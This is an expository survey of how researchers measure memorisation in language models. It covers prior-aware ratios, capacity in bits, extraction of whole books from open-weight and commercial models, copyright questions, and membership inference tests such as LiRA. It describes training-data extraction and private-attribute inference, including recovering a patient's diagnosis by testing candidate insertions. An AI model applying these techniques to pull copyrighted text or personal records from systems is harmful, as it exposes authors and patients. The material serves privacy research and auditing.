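Suppose a model trained on court records gives "John Doe" probabilities of 0.02, 0, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.005 after five random prefixes, an average of 0.01. The table compares "John Doe" with an invented rare name that the model produces equally often after its own prefix.

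| Suffix | After its own prefix | After random prefixes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Doe | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Tobias Wrenfield | 0.04 | one in ten million | 400,000 |

If *n* is 50, only the rare name counts as memorised.

The estimate is right on average, and its variance is at most 1/(4*c*). Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000 prefixes, which keeps the standard error below about 0.7 percentage points, but that bound is still far larger than one in ten million. If only one prefix in a million concerns Wrenfield, a sample of 5,000 will almost certainly miss him, and the estimated ratio could be wrong by a factor of thousands. The verdict would usually stay the same, because the ratio would still be far above 50.

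### Agreement with retraining

Tiwari and colleagues checked their ratio against counterfactual memorisation, which measures how much training on a text changes a model's performance on it. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and chose 50 prefix-suffix pairs. Each suffix was a name, ranging from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to names like "Starlicide", which occurs once. For each pair, they trained another model with that pair removed from the data, but kept the name wherever it followed other words.

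The correlation between the two scores was 0.71. This is encouraging, but the way the scores are built accounts for some of it:

counterfactual = log *P*(*s* | *p*) in the full model − log *P*(*s* | *p*) in the retrained model,

prior-aware = log *P*(*s* | *p*) in the full model − log *P*(*s*) in the full model.

Both quantities subtract from the same term, so they would tend to rise and fall together even if the subtracted terms were unrelated. Tiwari and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and recommend the ratio for ranking texts, not as a calibrated replacement for retraining.

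They also planted 25 target texts in small training sets, using different mixtures of exact copies and altered versions that shared only a fifth of the tokens. Both scores rose as exact copies replaced altered ones. This supports the ranking, although real collections contain many kinds of similarity besides shared tokens.

### How many texts fail the test

The main experiments used two families of openly available models, OPT and Llama, with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the texts that passed the threshold *m* failed the ratio test. Earlier methods would have labelled all of these texts memorised. The failure rate was highest for four-token names, many of which belonged to politicians, celebrities or countries.

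Tiwari and colleagues also tested 1,000 texts from a public challenge in extracting training data. Each occurs only once in the training collection, yet about 40% were "common". But a text with no exact duplicates can still have near-copies, and models may have memorised some of the 40% from these, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The percentages also depend on *n*, which Tiwari and colleagues set separately for each model by averaging the ratio over stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". The first half of a stock phrase makes the second half much more likely than usual, so this threshold partly accounts for context. But a text can also fail the threshold even when its prefix raised its probability considerably. The threshold does not guarantee a particular false-positive rate. For four-token names, the number of texts that passed was stable until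 the researchers cut *n* by more than half. For fifty-token suffixes, only 4 to 29 texts passed in the OPT models, so percentages for long passages are based on very few cases.

Some of the published ratios are hard to square with the definition. The ratio for "Saginaw Bay", at the end of a phrase about a tributary, is 2.9. If the name's probability after its own prefix was above 0.01, its average probability after random prefixes must have been above

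0.01 / 2.9 ≈ 0.3%,

as if one passage in 300 led to this bay in Michigan. The published scores may be on a different scale, such as an average per token.

Tiwari and colleagues say that their method audits known pairs of prefix and suffix and does not show the most an attacker could obtain. An attacker who tries other prompts may find records that the auditor never tested. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities and a sample of its training data. The method is so far untested on models further trained to follow instructions, because random web text may no longer represent the prompts those models expect.

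### Two ways the ratio can mislead

Two invented examples show how the ratio can be wrong in both directions. In one, a training text counts from 41 to 48. In the other, a hospital note says that a named patient has type 2 diabetes. The last column gives the probability after the same prefix in a model trained without the text.

| Suffix | After its own prefix | After random prefixes | Ratio | Trained without the text |
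|---|---|---|---|---|
| "45, 46, 47, 48" | 0.98 | one in a million | 980,000 | 0.98 |
| "type 2 diabetes" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.12 |

With *n* at 50, the counting sequence counts as memorised and the diagnosis does not. Retraining gives the opposite answer in both cases.

The diagnosis gets a low ratio because it is common in the hospital's notes. Tiwari and colleagues argue that common personal information is not unique enough to meaningfully violate privacy. That is reasonable for a placeholder like "John Doe", but the secret here is the link between a name and a diagnosis, which a model can reveal even if thousands of other patients have diabetes. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe when the sensitive value is common.

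The counting sequence passes because the rest of it follows from its prefix by a rule. Ghosh and colleagues similarly note that many models can count from 1 to 1,000 without having trained on that exact text. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the training texts that a family of models could complete exactly. They classed texts that repeat a phrase or count upwards, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", as "reconstruction". These barely increased between models of 70 million and 12 billion parameters, while texts that followed neither pattern and had few duplicates rose from 4.5% to 11.3% of all exact completions. Even small models evidently handle simple patterns well, so a tester can expect these false alarms in models of any size.

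### National and local baselines

Averaging over random prefixes is like guessing a census answer from national shares. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a country but 90% of one block. Someone who names that group for everyone on the block will be right 90% of the time, 45 times the national share, without using any resident's own answer. The Census Bureau avoided this mistake by basing both its guesses, the most common value and the proportional guess, on the make-up of the block. For a language model, the local baseline is the probability of the right continuation after similar prefixes whose texts were not in the training data.

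For the counting sequence, a tester could try other stretches of numbers. If the model continues those equally well, its ability to count is enough to explain its success with 41 to 48. For ordinary prose, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used comparable unseen text as a baseline in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They found that one model produced the correct ten-token suffix for unseen text about 24% as often as for text from its training data.

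Another experiment with invented job applications shows why the comparison needs new cases. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models to give each applicant's portal number. The researchers had computed these numbers from details in the application, using a rule that the text never stated. The easiest rule combined a code for the type of job with the minute the application arrived. The models learned this rule well enough to give the right number for 30% to 100% of new applicants, and larger models did better. When the researchers stopped training at the usual point, these models had memorised almost nothing.

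None of the models learned the four harder rules. With much longer training, the models instead started to link each number to the applicant's name and application code. For one of these rules, the two larger models could eventually give the numbers of 15–20% of the training applicants without being shown the rest of the application. Models trained on other applicants could not do this for any of these applicants.

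A portal number is very unlikely after a random application, so the prior-aware ratio would be high whether a model had learned the easy rule or memorised the numbers. Performance on new applicants distinguishes the two cases. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn of the same problem with general-purpose reference models. Such a model accounts for grammar and common phrases but not for the skill the target model has just learned, so a well-trained target can appear to have memorised even texts it has never seen.

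### A language with known probabilities

In ordinary language, nobody knows exactly how predictable a text should be. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by inventing a language. It has 60 words, in six categories of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and one word from category U at either the beginning or the end. This allows

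2 × 10⁶ = 2,000,000

equally likely sentences. There are 100,000 possible combinations of the five core words. The researchers trained models on every sentence that used 50,000 of these combinations, which is half of the language, and kept some of the other combinations for testing.

They measured how well a model predicts a sentence in bits. A sentence with probability *P* takes −log₂ *P* bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. A model that has learned nothing gives each of the 60 words the same chance in all six positions, and needs

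6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.

A perfect generaliser, which has learned the whole grammar but retains nothing about particular sentences, gives each grammatical sentence a probability of one in two million. It needs

log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits.

Wang and colleagues subtract 35.44 from a model's figure to get its compression score, so a perfect generaliser scores −14.51. Lower scores mean better prediction.

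If the average score on familiar sentences is below −14.51, the model must have memorised something about them. Probabilities add up to 1, so a model can give more probability to the familiar half of the language only by giving less to the other half. Learning the grammar would not cause this, because the grammar is the same for both halves. A single sentence could score below −14.51 for another reason, such as the model giving slightly too much probability to one of its words. Such errors would not bring the average across thousands of familiar sentences below the limit.

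Memorisation can improve the score only slightly. A model that had memorised the training set perfectly would give each of its million sentences a probability of one in a million, which corresponds to 19.93 bits and a score of −15.51. Perfect recall therefore improves the average by only one bit, compared with more than fourteen from learning the grammar.

Wang and colleagues tested three small models. Early in training, scores for familiar and unseen combinations fell together towards −14.51 in all three. In the smallest model, both stayed near that level. In the medium-sized model, scores for familiar sentences later fell below it while those for unseen sentences rose above it, and the gap was wider in the largest model. By the end, the largest model gave almost every familiar sentence tested a higher probability than the unseen ones. Training lasted for about 128 passes through the data,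 so the experiment shows what heavy repetition can do but doesn't measure how much a commercial model memorises.

The invented language also shows how much context alone can raise the prior-aware ratio. Take a particular word from category E. After a prefix that ends with a D word, the perfect generaliser gives it a probability of 1/10. If the tester cuts sentences at random positions, an E word comes next only one time in six, so the average probability of this particular word is 1/60. The ratio is

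(1/10) / (1/60) = 6,

although this model has memorised no sentences. A baseline that used only prefixes ending in D words would give a ratio of 1.

### Counting memorised information in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, extend this kind of measurement to real text, where the true probabilities are unknown. They use a reference model in place of the perfect generaliser and define what they call unintended memorisation as the number of bits by which the trained model shortens the description of a text. In practice they estimate it as

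log₂ [max(*P*_target, *P*_reference) / *P*_reference].

The result is zero if the reference model predicts the text at least as well as the target does. In the hospital example, the patient's note raised the probability of the telephone number from one in a billion to 0.65. The model has therefore memorised 29.3 bits, almost all of the 29.9 bits in a random nine-digit number. It has memorised only 0.02 bits of the diagnosis.

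This measure handles rules correctly if the reference model has learned them. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits. A model that produces the answer appears to have memorised about 103 bits if the digits are treated as random, but it has memorised almost none when measured against a reference model that can do the calculation.

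Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no regularities to learn, to measure how much a model can memorise in total. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. The total a model memorised rose as the researchers added strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could hold the equivalent of about 36,000 strings. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits memorised per parameter.

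If the same rate held for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the model could memorise an average of about 0.002 bits per token. But it need not spread its capacity evenly across tokens. Memorising one telephone number would use the average share of about 15,600 tokens, which a model of that size could easily spare. A low average is therefore weak evidence that any particular record is safe.

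Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter assumes that a model's probabilities can approximate the length of the shortest possible description of a text, which nobody can compute exactly. Training may also fail to use all of a model's capacity, so the figure is a lower bound. The estimate also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same approach with random labels and gives an estimate of about 0.78 bits per parameter.

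The choice of reference model matters most for real text. Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a much larger collection that included the target's training texts. Such a reference may have memorised some of the same passages, and the formula would then count them as generalisation. A reference trained without the text, as in a leave-one-out comparison, avoids this problem. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on deduplicated web text, models trained on enough data completed their training texts hardly more often than unseen texts, so generalisation explained nearly all the exact matches.

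Morris and colleagues also conclude that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. Wang and colleagues dispute this because their models generalised from the start. Recording which 50,000 of the 100,000 combinations were in the training set takes about 100,000 bits. The layers of Wang and colleagues' largest model have roughly 200,000 parameters, enough to store about 700,000 bits at the rate per parameter given by Morris and colleagues, so the model learned the grammar while it still had plenty of room to memorise. However, Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of varied web text, whereas Wang and colleagues followed single models through training on a very regular language, where a few rules predict far more than any memorised sentence could.

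## Long passages from books compared with text the model never saw

Unlike Wang and colleagues' invented language, a novel has no known probabilities. Researchers can instead test a model on passages so long that it is unlikely to reproduce them from a general knowledge of English, then compare its performance on similar text outside its training data. Books suit both steps because they are long and many new ones have come out since the models were trained.

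### How fast the probability falls

Researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens from a known training text, prompt the model with the first 50 (the prefix), and compare its output with the other 50 (the suffix, roughly 37 words). In the simplest test, the model always picks its most likely next token, and the output must match the suffix exactly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the probability that the model would generate the exact suffix. This takes one pass through the model and no sampling, and it distinguishes a passage the model would produce in half of attempts from one it would produce once in a thousand.

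The table shows the probability of an exact match if every token in the suffix is equally predictable.

| Probability of each token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% |

A model that gives each correct token a 50% chance predicts the text fairly well, but it would still need about a quadrillion attempts, on average, to produce 50 tokens exactly. If the passage appears after a few attempts, the model must have given almost every correct token a probability close to 1. Ordinary prose is rarely that predictable, because most sentences could have continued in many ways. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unless the text is a counting sequence, a licence or something else that follows a rule or a template.

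Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average (geometric mean) of about 87% per token. They limited sampling to the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step, a common setting.

### Books in models that anyone can download

The study tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. Cooper and colleagues moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, which produced roughly 27,000 overlapping passages. Given the words before one quotation from the novel, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1 had a 35% probability of generating it, so a user would need about three attempts on average to get it.

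By this test, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model with 70 billion parameters, which had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. An average over all 200 books would have hidden this, which matters because copyright cases concern particular works.

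The window test supplies 50 tokens of the true text every time, so it doesn't show that someone without the book could obtain the text. Cooper and colleagues therefore also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it produced nearly the whole book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports a 99.2% match. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "mom" for "mum", because the researchers compared the output with the British edition and the model had probably memorised the American one.

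The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which Meta had also trained on. The model wrote a different story, but it gave the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. It had retained facts about the book but could not reproduce its text, and those facts could have come from reviews as easily as from the novel.

### Books in commercial systems

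Companies that sell access to their models seldom reveal the probabilities needed for the window test. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) could therefore only compare the books with text collected from four such systems in August and September 2025. The researchers added up the lengths of long, unbroken stretches nearly identical to the original and divided the total by the length of the book.

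| System | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

*Harry Potter* was again unusual. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. But they recovered at least 94% of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at least 94% of two older ones, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

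These figures do not rank the four models by how much they have memorised, because each comes from a single run with settings chosen separately for each system. Companies also add safeguards meant to stop their products from reciting books. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is little guide to how much of the later chapters it holds. A high figure is good evidence that a model holds the text, but a model with a low figure may hold it too.

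### The same procedure on unseen text

No model could write 95% of a published novel by luck, but a shorter match may come from the extraction procedure itself rather than from memorisation. This is the central argument Cooper and colleagues make in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, published in July 2026. They argue that reproducing a training text proves nothing until someone has tried the same procedure on matched texts from outside the training data. The model can't have memorised those texts, so its success with them shows how much the procedure achieves without memorisation.

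The simplest example is a prompt that asks a model to repeat a passage word for word. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so for 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen. The answer was in the prompt in both cases. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for evidence of widespread memorisation.

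A published method has a subtler version of this fault. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a sentence as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token sentence, so the line counted as memorised. But a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA finals, long after Meta had finished training the model, also counted as memorised, because the search found a 22-token prompt for that 23-token sentence.

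The prompt for Brunson's remark was mostly gibberish, but it contained several words from the remark, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". The method doesn't prevent the search from putting part of the answer in the prompt. The prompt for Gretzky's line had no such overlap, and Llama 2 may well have memorised the line. The experiment shows only that passing this test doesn't prove memorisation.

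The demonstration is not an exact replication. In 11 of 16 runs, the published code reported success with prompts that did not make the model reproduce the sentence. Cooper and colleagues therefore changed the rule to require an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. For a 23-token sentence, that allows a total probability as low as

0.9²³ ≈ 9%.

The same problem can affect tests on books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gave models detailed plot summaries of the test excerpts and counted matches of five or more consecutive words. The summaries supplied names, events and distinctive phrases. The researchers removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble new ones from words in the summary. Measuring how many matches arose this way would require running the test with summaries of books the model never saw.

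### Setting the threshold

Unseen text can also show how high a probability must be to count as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They calculated the probability of each suffix and set the threshold at the fifth-highest value among the unseen passages, for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

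The reasoning needs no assumption about how the probabilities are distributed. Suppose someone tests one more unseen passage, chosen in the same way as the 5,000. It is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. To beat the fifth-highest of the others, it has to take one of the top five places, and the chance of that is

5/5,001 ≈ 0.1%.

With 5,000 unseen passages for comparison, no test of this kind can guarantee a false-positive rate below 1/5,001. The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so a researcher who tested 5,000 unseen passages at a false-positive rate of 1/1,000 should expect about five false alarms.

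| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of that test | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above the threshold, minus 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The first two rows use the simple test, in which the model always picks its most likely token. The model completed ten times as many short suffixes as long ones, but many of the short ones were predictable. A ten-token suffix therefore needs a probability above 95% to count as memorised, while a 50-token suffix needs only about one in 100,000. By this stricter standard, the long suffixes revealed more than twice as much memorisation as the short ones.

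For whole books, Cooper and colleagues paired four titles from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. For each pair, they set the threshold at the probability of the later book's most probable 50-token passage, rounded up to the next power of ten.

| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Share of the earlier book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
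| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

This version has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent draws from a population. Even if a model had seen neither book in a pair, one of them would still contain the most predictable passage. A single passage above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, and *Killer Instinct* had exactly one. But two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* passed the threshold, which luck cannot explain. When Cooper and colleagues made the thresholds 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of that novel still passed, as did 46.4% of *The Hunger Games*.

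The 2025 study's criterion of 0.1% was therefore very cautious and missed a lot of weakly memorised text, though much of that text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Making 100,000 attempts at each passage would be enough to obtain only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and that someone could realistically obtain.

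Beam search, an alternative to random sampling, keeps track of many likely continuations at once. Using about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, it recovered word for word a further 1.8% of the novel that 100,000 samples would probably have missed.

### What counts as a matched text

The matched comparison tests the same model on different texts, which takes far less compute than testing the same text on a retrained model, but it depends on choosing comparable texts. If the unseen texts are harder to predict than the ones under test, the threshold will be too low and ordinary predictability will look like memorisation. If some of the supposedly unseen texts were in the training data, the threshold will usually be too high and the test will miss real cases.

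The surest way to find unseen text is to use text written after training ended, but newer text mentions people and events absent from the training data. Suppose the most predictable unseen article has a probability of 10⁻⁸ only because it is full of new names, and would otherwise have reached 10⁻⁵. Any older article with a probability between those two values would then be wrongly counted as memorised. Later books in the same series reduce this problem, since they share characters and settings with the earlier ones.

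Text with a recent date can also contain older passages. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 unseen Wikipedia passages. Removing those 12 raised the measured rate of memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest threshold. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and borrows lines from *The Hunger Games*. Because the highest value alone set the threshold, one quotation that the model had memorised could have hidden most of the memorisation in the earlier novel. The researchers used an AI model to trace suspicious passages to their sources, and a person checked each one before removing it.

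Genre and style matter because some kinds of writing are much more predictable than others. Even among the four later books, the thresholds differ by a factor of a million. Comparing a novel with unseen news reports, or a software licence with unseen novels, could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

Fame is the hardest feature to match. Many people quote a famous passage, so a model has probably trained on it many times, while a new passage has had no time to become famous. Brunson's remark resembles Gretzky's in length and subject but not in fame. Readers also discuss famous novels at length, which can teach a model the plot and characters without the text. For some works there is no close match. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a tester would have to compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with unseen mysteries by other writers. The result would show only that the model predicts Holmes better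 than mysteries in general.

Cooper and colleagues count a text as seen if the training data contains a near-copy of it. Liu and colleagues deleted the exact copies of some texts from the training data, and their models still completed those texts. Cooper and colleagues criticise them for counting such texts as unseen. A matched comparison can therefore show that a model memorised a passage from some version of it, but not which copy mattered or whether deleting one would have changed the result.

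### Long passages and census records

Ruggles and Van Riper's null model for the census served the same purpose as comparing book passages with text a language model never saw. Their random draws from the national population matched the age and sex of someone on a block more than half the time. For a passage from a book, a later book by the same author is a more specific baseline, closer to the Census Bureau's guesses from the make-up of each block.

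Long prose is easier to judge mainly because a model is so unlikely to reproduce it by chance. Picking one of the 9,576 possible census records for a person in a given block takes about 13 bits, and a wrong guess can still match a neighbour. Even the most predictable 50-token passage in *The Secret of Secrets* had a probability of no more than 10⁻²¹, or about 70 bits. Accidental matches are therefore the main issue in the argument about the census, but they hardly matter for a page of a novel.

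Long matches are useful because they rarely occur by chance, but some short matches are also unlikely to be chance. The telephone number in the hospital example is only a few tokens long. If a model produces it readily but can't produce the numbers of patients who arrived after training, the match is better evidence of memorisation than a ten-token match in ordinary prose. A short, common phrase such as "type 2 diabetes" is still hard to judge, as it was with the prior-aware score.

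### Whether the model contains a copy

More than a hundred lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright. Most concern the use of works in training or the text that models produce. Another question is whether the model itself contains copies of those works. If it does, duplicating the model may infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it for them. This would matter most for open-weight models, because each download makes another copy.

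Two European courts reached different answers in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, brought by a German society that collects royalties for musicians, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, which had also appeared in its output. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The cases involved different models, media and evidence, so they do not necessarily conflict. When Lemley and Cooper wrote in mid-2026, the Munich decision was under appeal and no American court had decided the question. (Lemley had previously represented defendants in several of the American cases.)

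American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. A model's parameters are stable, and it doesn't matter that nobody can read a novel directly in them, since the same is true of a compressed file. But a compressed file gives the same result every time, while a model may produce the passage in one attempt and something else in the next. At the other extreme, nobody would say that a word processor contains every novel it can produce, because the user has to type them in.

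Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. The hard cases are works that the model outputs only once in a thousand or more attempts. If the model contains that one output, it seemingly also contains the other 999, along with more possible texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model probably does not contain a copy of such a work in the legal sense, even though it has memorised the work.

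They also give the argument against this conclusion. The memorised passage may have a probability of one in a thousand while each alternative has one in a hundred million, in which case a matched comparison would identify it easily. Beam search might even find it in a single run, because it looks for the most likely text instead of drawing at random. The effort required therefore depends on the method, and a model judged to contain no copy today could be judged to contain one when methods improve, even if its parameters stay the same.

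A court that found a copy in the model might still consider it trivial if users can't practically reach it, or excuse it as fair use, the American exception that two district courts have applied to training. Otherwise, the remedies could include destroying the model. Lemley and Cooper find the functional test unsatisfying and would prefer the law to focus on what a model outputs. That would suit a novelist whose main worry is that people will read the book without paying, but it would give less protection to an author who objects to a company distributing a model from which someone may later recover the text.

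## Testing whether one record was in the training data

An author or a patient may want to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular text, even if they can't get the model to output it. Membership inference is the attempt to determine this from the model's behaviour. Researchers first tried it on genetic data, to detect one person's DNA in a mixture (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021, *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*). Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied it to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They included models trained on hospital discharge records, where merely being in the data can be sensitive.

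### Scores with and without the item

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) treats membership inference as a hypothesis test, in which the tester uses what they observe to decide whether the developer trained the model with the record or without it. The paper's method, LiRA, has four steps.

1. Train many models on random halves of a pool of data, so that about half the models train on the item and half do not.
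2. Take the probability *p* that each model gives to the correct answer for the item, and convert it to the score log[*p* / (1 − *p*)].
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the item and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Calculate the same score for the model under test, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

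A high ratio is evidence that the item was in the training data. Suppose the scores for a patient's note average 4 in models trained with it and 2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the model under test scores 4.5, the ratio is

exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−2.5²/2) ≈ 20.

The tester still has to choose a threshold. A threshold of 5.09 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that 0.1% of models trained without the note exceed it. About 14% of models trained with the note do. The score of 4.5 is below this threshold, although it is 20 times as likely with the note as without it.

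An older test, by Yeom and colleagues, applies one threshold to every item and counts those the model predicts well as members. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a model that sorts photographs into ten classes, using equal numbers of members and non-members. It was right 60% of the time, but this average was misleading. Among the 1% of photographs that the model predicted best, only 48% were members, because some photographs are easy for any model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test found practically no members, while LiRA found 8.4% of them. At the same rate, LiRA found 27.6% of members when the photographs were sorted into a hundred classes, and 1.4% when the items were Wikipedia sentences in a small language model.

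The meaning of a false-positive rate depends on what the tester varies. Ye and colleagues distinguish experiments that retrain the model around a fixed item from experiments that try many items on a fixed model. Retraining follows the leave-one-out comparison, but an outsider with one finished model can usually only try many items. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the need to retrain as the main obstacle to using such tests routinely.

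### When members are rare

Suppose a test finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and someone applies it to 100,000 patients' notes, of which the developer used 1,000. The test correctly flags 100 of the 1,000 members. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,000, which is 99 notes. A positive result is therefore right

100 / (100 + 99) ≈ 50%

of the time. If half the notes had been members, the same test would have been right 99% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of the candidates are members,

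precision = *p* × TPR / [*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR],

where TPR is the share of members that the test finds and FPR is the false-positive rate.

In a 2025 keynote, *Privacy Risks in Machine Learning*, Domingo-Ferrer argued that a reliable test needs a precision of at least 95%, even when members are rare. In the example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.005%. He reported that none of 13 prominent attacks met this standard while also using a reasonable amount of computation and working against accurate models that do not overfit. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that, when members were rare, LiRA's precision dropped substantially for models that generalise well, although its ranking of items remained informative.

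A standard of 95% makes sense for accusing a developer of using someone's data, but it is too strict for a hospital auditing its own model. In the example, a flagged note has a 50% chance of being a member, up from 1% before the test, so the hospital can start by checking the flagged notes against its records.

### What a match reveals about a person

Even a correct result may reveal little about anyone. Domingo-Ferrer imagines an attacker, Alice, who wants to know whether her neighbour Neil is in a model's training data. She knows his quasi-identifiers, such as his age and job, and discovers that a record with those values was in the data. If the data cover only part of the population, the record could belong to somebody else with the same age and job, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was in them.

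Alice still cannot tell which income is Neil's if several member records match what she knows about him and show clearly different incomes. Disclosure control relies on the same two protections, sampling and the variety that l-diversity requires. Domingo-Ferrer points out that developers can easily use both.

An invented region of 8,000 people shows how much sampling helps. Age, sex and job single out 1,000 of them. Another 2,000 people form pairs who share the same values, and the remaining 5,000 form groups of five. An agency includes each person in its sample with probability *f*. A group of *j* people produces a record that is unique in the sample when the agency picks exactly one of them, which has probability

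*j* × *f* × (1 − *f*)^(*j*−1).

| Share of population sampled | Expected records unique in the sample | Of these, unique in the population | Probability that a sample unique is a population unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,080 | 900 | 83% |
| 50% | 1,156 | 500 | 43% |
| 10% | 608 | 100 | 16% |
| 1% | 78 | 10 | 13% |

If Alice finds a record that is unique in the 10% sample and matches Neil, there is only a 16% chance that nobody else in the region matches it. However small the sample, this probability never falls below 12.5%, the share of the population who are unique.

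Sampling also fails to protect people the attacker already knows are unique, such as Clara, the town's only Maltese resident in the invented survey. Full coverage of the population is therefore one way to make a match conclusive, but it isn't the only way, contrary to what Domingo-Ferrer's argument implies.

### Long, distinctive texts

His argument is much weaker for a long text. Suppose a patient wrote the hospital a 300-word letter of complaint. Nobody else has written the same 300 words, so the letter is unique in the population even if the developer trained on only 1% of the hospital's letters. The patient cannot plausibly say that the matching letter was someone else's.

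Variety in diagnoses doesn't protect the letter either, because no other letters share its wording but give different diagnoses. An attacker who had the whole letter except the diagnosis could insert each possible diagnosis in turn and see which version scored highest. Domingo-Ferrer describes the same procedure for tables, with one membership test for each disease a person might have. For the letter, the attacker would also need to allow for some diagnoses being more likely than others in any letter.

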